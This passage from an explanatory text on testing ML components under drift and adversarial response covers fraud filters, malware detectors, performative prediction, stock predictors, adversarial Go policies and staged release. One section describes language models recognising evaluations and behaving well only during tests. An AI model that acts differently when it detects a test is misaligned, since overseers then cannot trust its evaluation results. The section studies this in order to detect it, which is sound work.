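For example, suppose a filter that the firm froze a year ago caught 76% of frauds in the latest month, 77% over the last three months and 81% over all twelve. The margins, set at two standard errors, are 2.9, 1.7 and 0.8 points. The twelve-month average differs from the three-month average by 4 points, and their two margins add up to only 2.5, so the twelve-month average's staleness is at least 1.5. Comparing it with the latest month gives only 1.3, so the method uses the larger figure, and the total is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The three-month average differs from the latest month by 1 point, which is within the margins, so its total is its own margin of 1.7. The latest month's total is likewise its margin, 2.9.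 The method picks the three-month window because it has the smallest total.

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the chosen estimate is at most a modest multiple of the best bound available from any window. To compare two models, they apply the method to the difference between the models' losses, and to choose among many, they run a knockout tournament. They tested this on two real tasks: estimating the weekly share of new machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, and predicting the prices of flats in Dubai by month. In each period, they used the method to choose among models fitted on windows of different lengths, and compared it with rivals that always judged the same models on a fixed number of recent periods.

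| Periods used to judge the models | Paper topics, excess error × 1,000 | Flat prices, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Chosen by the method | 2.4 | 0.071 |

On each task, a fixed window did slightly better than the adaptive method, but the best window differed between tasks. A team that chose 64 periods because it worked well on the papers task would have done badly on the flats task. The adaptive method protects against choosing a poor window, although it did beat every fixed window in a simulation with strong drift and little noise. Han and colleagues set one of the noise terms to zero in their experiments, so their proof doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

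*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) applies a similar idea to choosing training data. The method uses the longest window of recent data whose fitted model isn't clearly worse than the models from shorter windows, judged on the data in those shorter windows. In a test on staffing for emergency departments in New York, using data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data. The method reduced costs by 3% to 64% compared with various alternatives.

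When choosing a training window, it is reasonable to keep old data until there is evidence against it, because a later test can still catch a mistake. The same leniency would be dangerous in the release test. Neither method accounts for seasons, so a firm preparing for December would have to decide for itself that last December is more relevant than October.

### Malware detectors in time order

Android malware is a good field for studying drift, because researchers have millions of dated apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, asked how much of the success that papers report for malware detectors would survive a test in time order. They sampled 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016. An app counted as benign if no antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they left out the cases in between. They trained on 2014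 and tested month by month on 2015 and 2016, under three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and benign apps in each test month must come from the same month.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10%.

The main comparison was between two published detectors. Drebin draws a linear boundary using features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid uses many decision trees to analyse how an app calls Android's functions. The table gives their F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and testing.

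| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training strictly before testing | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Much malware comes in families of closely related programs, just as frauds come in groups that belong to the same attack. Cross-validation nearly always puts some member of each family in the training data, but a detector in use has to handle new families.

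A high share of malware in the data could hide the entire drop in scores. With 90% malware in training and testing, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even in strict time order. A detector that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on such a test, so those high scores are almost no evidence of skill.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under the curve of monthly scores. If sₖ is the score in month k of N, then

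$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}$$

By this measure, a neural network came first over the two years with 0.64, although Drebin did better in the first few months. In the extended *TESSERACT* study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, the network's lead did not last. These are average F1 scores by year since training:

| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
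|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Drebin stayed at about 0.74 for nine months and then dropped to 0.62 in the next quarter. Kan and colleagues fitted each detector in this comparison only once, so its age and the calendar date increase together, as in a single row of the fraud table. The drop therefore doesn't show that detectors last nine months.

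Using the same 259,230 apps, Chow and colleagues trained detectors on each year in turn and tested them on the following year. Drebin scored 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, while MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only the last pair of years would have ranked MalScan above Drebin. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and spread over several starting dates. The four used here are still a small sample.

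They also show that testing in time order isn't enough on its own. In a separate experiment, they took benign apps from Google Play and malicious ones from other app stores. One detector scored 0.94 when the test apps followed the same split and 0.08 when the stores were swapped. It had largely learned to recognise the store. A time-ordered test would not have revealed this if the apps were split between stores in the same way every year.

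### The malware results up to 2025

Newer collections extend the test to 2025, and the fall is at least as large. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on about two years of apps from a collection of just over a million. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trained on apps from 2013 alone, from a collection of 858,859. Both tested LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. The *McNdroid* collection also records what each app does when it runs, but the results below use only features that researchers can read without running the app.

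| Measure | Baseline | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Haque and colleagues | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Malware missed, Haque and colleagues | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| F1, Kamol and colleagues | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |

Haque and colleagues used held-out months from the training years as their baseline, while Kamol and colleagues used 2014, the year after training. The share of missed malware is more informative than F1, which also depends on how much malware each year's sample contains. In the results from Haque and colleagues, the false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a firm that monitored only complaints about false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

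The scores varied greatly between years, with no simple relationship between age and performance. Some of the detectors that Kamol and colleagues tested did better on data from 2018–25 than on data from 2016–17. Malware authors adapt to detectors, so part of the fall in performance is a response to the detectors rather than natural drift. But ordinary software changed too. In the features that describe an app's internal structure, benign apps moved further from their 2013 pattern than malicious ones did.

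Kamol and colleagues also tested detectors that update themselves each month using labels for 400 selected apps. The better of the two methods scored 95.9% in 2014, 87.0% in 2016–17 and 70.5% in 2018–25. That is far better than the frozen LightGBM detector did, although the methods differ in more than their updates. If the payments firm plans to refit its filter, testing a frozen one could therefore greatly underestimate performance in the later years.

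Combining all three kinds of feature also seemed to help, raising LightGBM's score for 2018–25 from 35.7% to 47.9%. But Kamol and colleagues report the best of several ways of combining them for each test period, which probably inflates the gain.

Pretrained AI models make a time-ordered test harder to arrange. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that classify apps without training on labelled malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. If the model behind such agents learned from text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test, so the test apps would not be later data for that model. A fair comparison would use apps that appeared after the model's training ended.

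### Do out-of-sample tests waste data?

Many economists dislike testing on later data because it leaves little data for the test. Inoue and Kilian (2004), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that when a variable seems to predict another over the full history but fails a test on later data, as commonly happens, the later test may have had too little power. Researchers often conclude instead that the full-sample result was a fluke. Inoue and Kilian add that a researcher can search through out-of-sample results as easily as in-sample ones, so splitting the data does not by itself protect against such a search.

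The loss of power can be large. Suppose an analyst has nine years of data and a real signal whose estimate over the whole period would be, on average, 2.5 standard errors above zero. The table shows the chance that one-sided tests at the 5% level detect this signal, and the chance that they "detect" a signal that disappeared after six years.

| Test | Signal lasts nine years | Signal disappears after six |
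|---|---|---|
| All nine years, one candidate | 80% | 51% |
| All nine years, corrected for 100 candidates | 21% | 5% |
| Last three years, one candidate fixed beforehand | 42% | 5% |

If the analyst tested only one idea, a test on the full sample is almost twice as likely to detect a lasting signal. A Bonferroni correction removes that advantage after about 15 candidates, and it requires an accurate count of the ideas tried. Analysts rarely know how many they and their predecessors have tried. A test on data that didn't exist when the analyst froze the candidate doesn't need this count. Inoue and Kilian's warning about searching applies to old data relabelled as "out of sample", which the analyst may have looked at many times.

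The results in the right-hand column differ because the tests answer different questions. The full-sample test correctly detects that the signal existed, which may be what someone studying how an economy worked over nine years wants to know. The payments firm needs to know whether its filter will work next quarter, and a test with a 51% chance of approving a signal that no longer exists is no use for that.

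A walk-forward test uses more of the data for testing than a single split does. If the analyst starts testing after three years, the test covers six years of results, and the chance of finding the lasting signal rises to about 65%. This assumes that the early fits, which have little training data, work as well as the later ones. An economist with a short history and a theory that clearly came before the data should probably prefer the full sample. The firm, by contrast, receives hundreds of new frauds each month, so it can wait for a test on later data.

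### One history can't contain every change

A walk-forward test produces many scores, but they all come from one sequence of events. Successive training windows overlap, and one unusual year affects every fit that includes it. If the engineers change the window or the starting date, they are still testing on the same history.

The limit matters most for changes that haven't happened yet. Suppose the firm's 24 months of records contain no sudden shock, such as a new payment method or a mass theft of card details. If shocks were independent and had the same chance p of occurring each month, the probability of 24 months without one would be (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 12%. Two years without a shock are therefore compatible with a chance of about 12% each month, and with a 78% chance of at least one in the coming year.

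More data from the same two years wouldn't narrow that range, because its width depends on the number of months rather than the number of payments. The engineers can look for records from other firms or countries that have been through such a shock, or simulate one in a stress test. Neither provides payments from fraudsters who have faced the new filter, because no such payments will exist until the firm uses it.

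## Testing when people or the component itself respond

The firm's new filter can catch 77% of frauds in a test on later payments but only 68% in live use, because nobody can react to the filter until it is released. The firm can still estimate the reaction before release or measure it during a limited release.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default.

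With performative predictions, the distribution of cases depends on the model in use. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of cases after its release and ℓ the loss. The average loss in use, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A test on past data measures the new model's loss on cases that arose under the old model:

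$$\mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{old}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta_{\text{new}})\big]$$

The filter's 9-point drop is the difference between these two quantities, if nothing else changed in the meantime.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own release produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively stable model can still perform badly, so "fixed point" is a less misleading name for it.

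Suppose a shop's staff put more goods on display when a model forecasts high sales, so that weekly sales average 10 + 0.5 × the forecast. Before release there is no forecast and sales average 10, so the fitted model predicts 10 and looks unbiased on any held-out data. After release, sales average 15. The shop retrains the model to predict 15, and sales rise again. The table compares this with a stronger reaction, with a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5.

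| Round | Forecast, factor 0.5 | Sales, factor 0.5 | Forecast, factor 1.2 | Sales, factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | no limit | no limit |

With a factor of 0.5, the forecast error halves each round, so the forecast settles at 20, but with a factor of 1.2 the error grows by a fifth each round and the forecast never settles.

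Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to converge on a single fixed point:

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that cases must travel to turn one set into the other. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, and its slope must change by at most β per unit change in the model or the data. For the squared error in the shop example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The condition can't be loosened in general, because if any one assumption fails, retraining may never settle. A team can check γ and β before release, since they depend only on the loss, but estimating ε requires data on how people react.

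### A fixed point can be the worst choice

In the shop example, the fixed point is also optimal if the random variation in sales doesn't depend on the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the fixed point isn't optimal. Suppose an event has a 70% chance for some people, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises that chance by 0.1 points. The fixed point is a prediction of 72.2%, which matches how often the event then happens. Predicting 75% gives the lowest squared error, although the event then happens only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it moves the outcome further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict. A firm that minimises loss in live use may therefore end up with a model that pushes people towards predictable behaviour.

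Perdomo and colleagues prove that fixed points, the models that retraining leaves unchanged, lie close to optimal models if the loss is strongly convex and people react weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can also converge on the worst possible model. Suppose it costs a bookshop θ²/2 to stock θ books, and customers will pay 0.8θ per book because full shelves attract keen buyers. The shop's model takes last month's price p as given and chooses the stock that maximises pθ − θ²/2, which is θ = p. The next price is then 0.8p, so the stock shrinks by a fifth every month towards zero. The true profit is 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², which is lowest when the shelves are empty. A team therefore can't conclude that its retrained models are getting better because they change less each time.

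Reactions to a fraud filter often work in the opposite direction from those in the shops. The filter becomes strict about one kind of payment, fraudsters stop using it, the retrained filter relaxes, and they return. If the outcome averages 10 − 1.2 × the prediction, retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, and the swings keep growing. If the team averages the data from the last two rounds, the predictions settle at about 4.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Earlier data doesn't help when the factor is +1.2, because the error then has the same sign in every round.

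All of these results assume that the same model produces the same data no matter when the firm releases it. That assumption fails when fraudsters spend months learning about a filter, because its catch rate can keep falling even if the firm never retrains it.

### When people change their features

Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their own features to get a better decision. In the usual model, a person with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise the reward from a favourable decision minus the cost of the change:

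$$\max_{x'}\;\big[r\,f(x')-c(x,x')\big]$$

Here f(x′) is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 otherwise, r is what that decision is worth, and c is the cost.

Suppose a bank approves loans for everyone with a credit score of at least 60, and a loan is worth the effort of raising the score by up to 10 points. Everyone between 50 and 60 will then raise their score to 60. If the bank moves the cut-off to 70, only people who started at 60 or above will reach it, so the bank approves exactly the people it wanted. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that when effort increases linearly with the size of the change, moving the cut-off by the largest worthwhile change gives the best linear classifier. However, people who started between 60 and 70 now have to work for a loan that they would have received without effort under the old cut-off.

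The bank also has to know how much people will raise their scores. If it assumes 5 points and the true figure is 10, it sets the cut-off at 65 and approves people who started at 55. If it assumes 10 and the true figure is 5, it turns away people who started between 60 and 65. If some people can raise their scores more easily than others, no single cut-off works for everyone.

People also may not respond in the way that is best for them. The usual model assumes that they know the classifier perfectly, but *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites field evidence that some people spend effort changing their features in the wrong direction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) therefore extends the model to people with behavioural biases, whether or not the firm using the classifier knows about those biases.

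A changed score can also reflect a real improvement. An applicant who pays off a debt may become a safer borrower, while one who opens an account just to raise her score does not. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates features that cause the outcome from features that only correlate with it, and assumes that the causal ones are harder to change. A bank testing for gaming should therefore track repayments as well as scores.

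### Stock returns after publication

Finance has decades of real data in which people may have responded to a predictor. A return predictor is a measurable property of a company, such as recent share price growth, that has been linked to higher or lower returns later. Once a journal publishes a predictor, traders can use it, and their trades may remove the profit. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate the effect of this trading from selection bias in the original research.

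They collected 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of stocks with the better predicted returns and selling the fifth with the worse, with small variations for predictors that take only two or three values. They then compared three periods:

| Period | Average length, months | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 | 0.582% |
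| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264% |

During the middle period, the data are new but most traders haven't read the paper. A drop in that period should therefore come mainly from the original researchers' luck and searching, and a further drop after publication should come from traders. McLean and Pontiff estimated both drops in one regression that gave each predictor its own baseline. The competing explanations predict different changes from the original return, in percentage points a month:

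| Explanation | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The original return was entirely statistical bias | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| Traders removed a real profit once they read about it | 0 | −0.582 |
| No bias and no reaction | 0 | 0 |
| Measured change | −0.150 | −0.337 |

The measured declines are 26% and 58%. (Simple averages give 31% and 55%. They differ because the regression weights the data differently.) McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, since some traders may have seen the paper before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are then a lower limit on the effect of publication. These estimates depend considerably on the sample. In an earlier draft from May 2013, with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff put the declines at about 10% and 35%.

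Several other results are consistent with traders reacting to publication. Trading volume in the relevant stocks rose after publication, and so did the gap in short selling (bets on a falling price) between the stocks to sell and the stocks to buy. Returns after publication were lower for predictors whose stocks are cheap to trade, where traders can remove a profit more easily. Returns also fell further for predictors with higher original returns, but selection bias would produce that pattern too.

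The main difficulty is that publication always comes after the sample ends, so a predictor is oldest in the months after publication. A predictor that weakened only because of age would show the same two drops. McLean and Pontiff still found a 53% decline after publication when they controlled for anything that affected all predictors in the same month, but that control doesn't remove the effect of an individual predictor's age.

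### The dispute over the cause

Nobody in this dispute claims that the whole decline is selection bias. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) argues that such bias should show up within months of the end of the sample, while the actual decline took about ten years. It estimates that publication bias accounts for about 12% of the original return, and at most 25%.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining decline is a reaction to publication. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) matched 200 published predictors with others found by a mechanical search, which tried about 29,000 accounting ratios and kept those with strong results over the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mechanically chosen ones kept 51%. Few of the mechanically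 chosen ratios can have had a paper of their own for traders to react to, yet their returns declined at about the same pace.

This weakens the case for a large effect from publication but doesn't rule one out. The search found many of the same themes as the published research, such as companies' investment and share issues, so traders who reacted to a paper on one theme would also have affected returns on similar ratios. Traders could also have run the same search themselves. But the timing suggests that something wider changed as well. Returns on the ratios that did best between 1963 and 1980 showed no average decline from 1981 to 2004, then fell to about 40% of their original level. Chen and colleagues mention the rise of the internet and learning from academic papers as proposed explanations.

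The 32 points therefore probably combine traders' reactions with change that would have happened anyway. McLean and Pontiff did not control when each paper came out. If journals had published a random half of the predictors and kept the other half secret, comparing the two halves over the same months would have separated the causes. A payments firm can run a similar test with a filter.

### A trained opponent against superhuman Go programs

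Traders and fraudsters look for weaknesses they can profit from, and a test can include such a search. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so one might expect this training to have exposed and removed its weaknesses.

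The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first version used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule, and the first version then lost all 1,000 games.

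When the researchers repeated the training against the protected version, the new opponent found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually detected the danger too late. Training this opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of 50 games.

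The same opponent loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a strong player in general. A human expert learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. People had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

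| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each trained defence worked well against the attacks it was trained on. After the nine rounds, the final defender beat all earlier attackers, but the 81% in the table came from a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute. Most successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which humans can easily learn to defend against. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, though none of the three defences had achieved that by 2024.

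### Why a good average doesn't limit the worst loss

If a situation makes up a share p of ordinary cases, the average loss L̄ limits the loss in that situation only to

$$L_{\text{worst}}\le\frac{\bar L}{p}$$

This limit is useless for a situation that arises in one ordinary Go game in 10,000. Losing every such game would lower a program's average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent that can create the situation at will would beat the program nearly every time.

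The same arithmetic applies to the fraud filter. Suppose it misses every fraud of one rare kind and catches 77% of the others. If fraudsters shift 12% of all frauds to the rare kind, the catch rate falls to 0.88 × 77%, or about 68%, although the filter hasn't changed.

Later studies of other games also found that an agent can play well against ordinary opponents and still be easy to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), on a digital card game, reports that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The study used only one training run per defence, so part of that gap could be luck. *GARIP* (2026) compared ways of training game-playing programs by freezing each program and training a new opponent against it. Plain self-play was among the easier methods to exploit in one game and the hardest to exploit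 in another, so a team needs to run this test on its own task.

### Components that can tell a test from real use

The component itself can also behave differently because it is being tested, even if it has no intentions. For example, if test payments all carry an unusual merchant code, a filter might learn to treat that code differently, and its test score would then be poor evidence of how it handles real payments.

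Language models can pick up much subtler clues that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, and that the improvement followed a power law.

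*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from prompts like those in ordinary use. The probes reached a ROC-AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, though picking the best layer may introduce some selection bias. This result shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the prompts, but the models may not use it, and the probes may partly be detecting differences in the prompts' style.

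A model can also represent a prompt as a test without mentioning this in its answer. A developer who only searches the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested could miss it. Developers measure evaluation awareness in different ways, so their reported figures are hard to compare.

Even a weak ability to detect the test matters when a team uses the test to choose a model. Suppose a team has 100 versions of a model. Ten of them detect the test and behave well only during it, and 95% of these pass, or 9.5 on average. The other 90 behave the same everywhere, and 30% of these pass, or 27 on average. Keeping only the models that pass therefore raises the share that can detect the test from 10% to 26%. A harder test of the same kind could make this worse, because it removes more of the models that behave the same everywhere.

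This calculation assumes that some models behave better when they recognise a test, which the probe results don't establish. A team can check for this by giving a model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks that look like tests and 4% of the ones that look real, the ordinary score is too optimistic. Equal rates are weaker evidence that recognising a test makes no difference, since the "real" versions may still contain clues the team overlooked. Tasks taken from actual use contain fewer such clues than tasks written for a test.

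### Simulated responders

A team can estimate people's reactions before release by simulating them. Perdomo and colleagues did this with real credit records:

1. Draw a person from the existing data.
2. Calculate how that person would change the features under their control, such as the number of open credit lines, given the model and the cost of each change.
3. Keep the true outcome the same and score the model on the changed features.

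A simulation is cheap and harms nobody, and it lets the team retrain the model through many rounds. But in its second step, the team has to assume the reaction it wants to measure. *How Strategic Agents Respond* compares formulas like this with responses generated by language models, which people may well consult about how to improve their chances. The generated responses give the team another set of assumptions to try, but they aren't evidence of what real applicants or fraudsters do.

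The firm should therefore run the simulation for a range of costs. If the filter falls below 75% even when changes are expensive for fraudsters, the engineers have good reason to redesign it. If it stays above 75% at every cost tested, they have learned only that it works against the reactions they thought of.

### Opponents with a stated budget

A trained opponent, or a team of people paid to attack the filter on an isolated copy, can find reactions that the engineers didn't think of. The result means little without the conditions of the attack. The report should state:

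- what the attacker could see, such as only the decisions, the risk scores or the whole model;
- how much time, money or compute the attacker had, and how many attempts;
- whether the attacker started from a known attack or from nothing;
- how many separate attackers tried, including the ones that failed;
- the exact version and settings of the component.

The Go defender from the nine rounds shows why these details matter. The final attacker from those rounds, which had 26% of the defender's training compute, won 42% of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. The new opponent that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, so a researcher who tested only that opponent might have wrongly called the defender safe with enough search.

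The component's worst loss is at least as large as the loss an attack causes, but a failed attack sets no upper limit. More training runs make it less likely that a weakness is missed. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, while five independent runs will all miss it about 17% of the time.

The component also has to stay as useful as it normally is during the test. *GARIP* notes that a program can look hard to exploit just by being passive. Similarly, a filter that blocks every payment would stop every attacker, so the firm should keep the share of honest payments blocked at its usual level.

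### Releasing to randomly chosen groups

Only a real release shows how real fraudsters react. To separate their reaction from drift, the firm can release the filter to a random half of its groups of merchants and keep the incumbent in the others. In the groups without the new filter, it should still record what the new filter would have decided, without acting on it. The response is then

$$\text{response}=\text{catch rate where it only records}-\text{catch rate where it blocks}$$

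Both rates come from the same filter in the same weeks, so a harder season or a new payment method should affect them equally. The remaining difference is that fraudsters in one set of groups have faced the new filter. If the two rates are 77% and 68%, the fraudsters' response accounts for the 9-point gap.

The firm should randomise groups instead of single payments. If each payment had an even chance of going through either filter, every fraudster would face a mixture of the two, and payments through both filters would reflect the same reaction. Groups should be as separate as possible, with few fraudsters active in more than one.

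The number of groups matters more than the number of payments. Suppose catch rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 6 points:

| Groups with the new filter | Groups without it | Standard error of the response, points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 |

The firm's four regions are too few to rule out luck. There are only six ways to choose two of them, so the two with the new filter would have the worst results by luck one time in six. With 40 groups of merchants, a 9-point response would be nearly five standard errors from zero.

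Even a well-run trial can underestimate the response. Fraudsters may also use their new methods in the groups without the filter, which lowers both catch rates and hides part of the difference. They also have less reason to adapt to a filter that covers half of the merchants than to one that covers all of them. And they may take longer to react than the trial lasts. In McLean and Pontiff's data on stock return predictors, returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points a month below their original level in the first two years after publication, and more than 0.4 points below it in the third and fourth.

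The firm may also never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, because no customer will later report it. Investigators should check a random sample of blocked payments in every group, using the same method for each. The trial exposes real customers to a filter that may fail, so the firm needs to set a rule for switching back before the trial starts.

Suppose the firm runs the trial with 20 groups on each side, and the new filter's catch rate in the groups where it blocks payments falls from 77% to 68% over three months. The standard error of the 68% is about 1.3 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 70%, below the 75% floor. The gradual fall suggests fraudsters are adapting, whereas an immediate drop would suggest the earlier test didn't match live conditions. The engineers could retrain the filter on the new frauds, but fraudsters would then react to the retrained version,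 so it would need its own trial.

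## Releasing in stages and monitoring in use

The trial in 20 groups of merchants kept a failing filter away from the other groups, but those 20 still had three months of extra fraud. The cost of such a failure depends on how many payments the filter handles and how long the firm takes to notice. Releasing in stages limits the number of payments, and monitoring helps the firm notice sooner.

### Three stages of release

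| Stage | Who decides on payments | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The incumbent, while the new filter only records its decisions | Software faults, missing inputs, drift since the release test | Any reaction to the new filter |
| Small share | The new filter, for 5% of merchants | Gross failures, complaints from blocked customers, some early reactions | Modest failures, reactions to a filter that covers everyone |
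| Wider release | The new filter, for half of the merchants and then all | Reactions at full scale, problems in small slices | Changes that haven't happened yet |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that silent running is standard practice among large payment processors. Silent running often exposes mundane faults, such as a feature that was always present in the stored data but arrives too late for a live decision. It can't show how fraudsters would react to the new model, because they still face the incumbent. Its labels are also incomplete, because the incumbent still blocks some payments before their outcomes can be observed.

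In the next stage, the firm should apply the new filter to whole groups of merchants chosen at random, as in the trial that measured fraudsters' reactions. If those groups include 5% of merchants, the filter will be tested on only about 42 of the 833 frauds in a month. That is enough to tell whether the filter misses most frauds, but far too few to tell whether it misses a few percentage points more than it should.

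The component should move to the next stage only if it passes a non-inferiority test on the new data. A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence, especially after a month with only 42 frauds.

### What to settle before the first live payment

Engineers who have spent a year on a filter will find reasons to give it one more week. The firm should therefore write down three things while nobody yet has a bad result to explain away:

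- The alarm: which measure the firm monitors, on which payments, and the exact value at which it acts. Software faults need a separate and faster rule, such as switching back if the filter blocks three times its usual share of payments within an hour.
- The fallback: the incumbent, which must keep receiving live inputs and scoring payments. A filter that has been idle for six months may not work when the firm needs it, so the engineers should practise the switch during the small-share stage.
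- The person who decides: one named employee on each shift, who may switch back without asking the team that built the filter. Somebody else can decide later whether to try again.

### Why an ordinary test fails if the firm repeats it

Suppose the firm tolerates a miss rate of 25% and tests each week, at the 5% level, whether that week's rate is significantly higher. If the true rate is exactly 25%, each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only that week's, lowers the yearly chance because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still more than a quarter.

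The 5% level applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance. A firm that tests every week and acts at the first significant result in effect chooses the sample size at which the data look worst. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives it as the reason continuous monitoring invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals.

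Frequent false alarms have a cost beyond the wasted work. After the third one, the person on shift may start to ignore them.

### Betting against the filter

An e-value avoids the problem. It is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if nothing is wrong, so a large value is unlikely unless something is wrong. One way to build an e-value is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the filter will miss the next fraud, at odds that are fair if the miss rate is 25%. If the gambler wins a lot of money, the miss rate is probably above 25%.

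Let zᵢ be 1 if the filter misses the i-th labelled fraud and 0 if it catches it. The gambler's money after t frauds is

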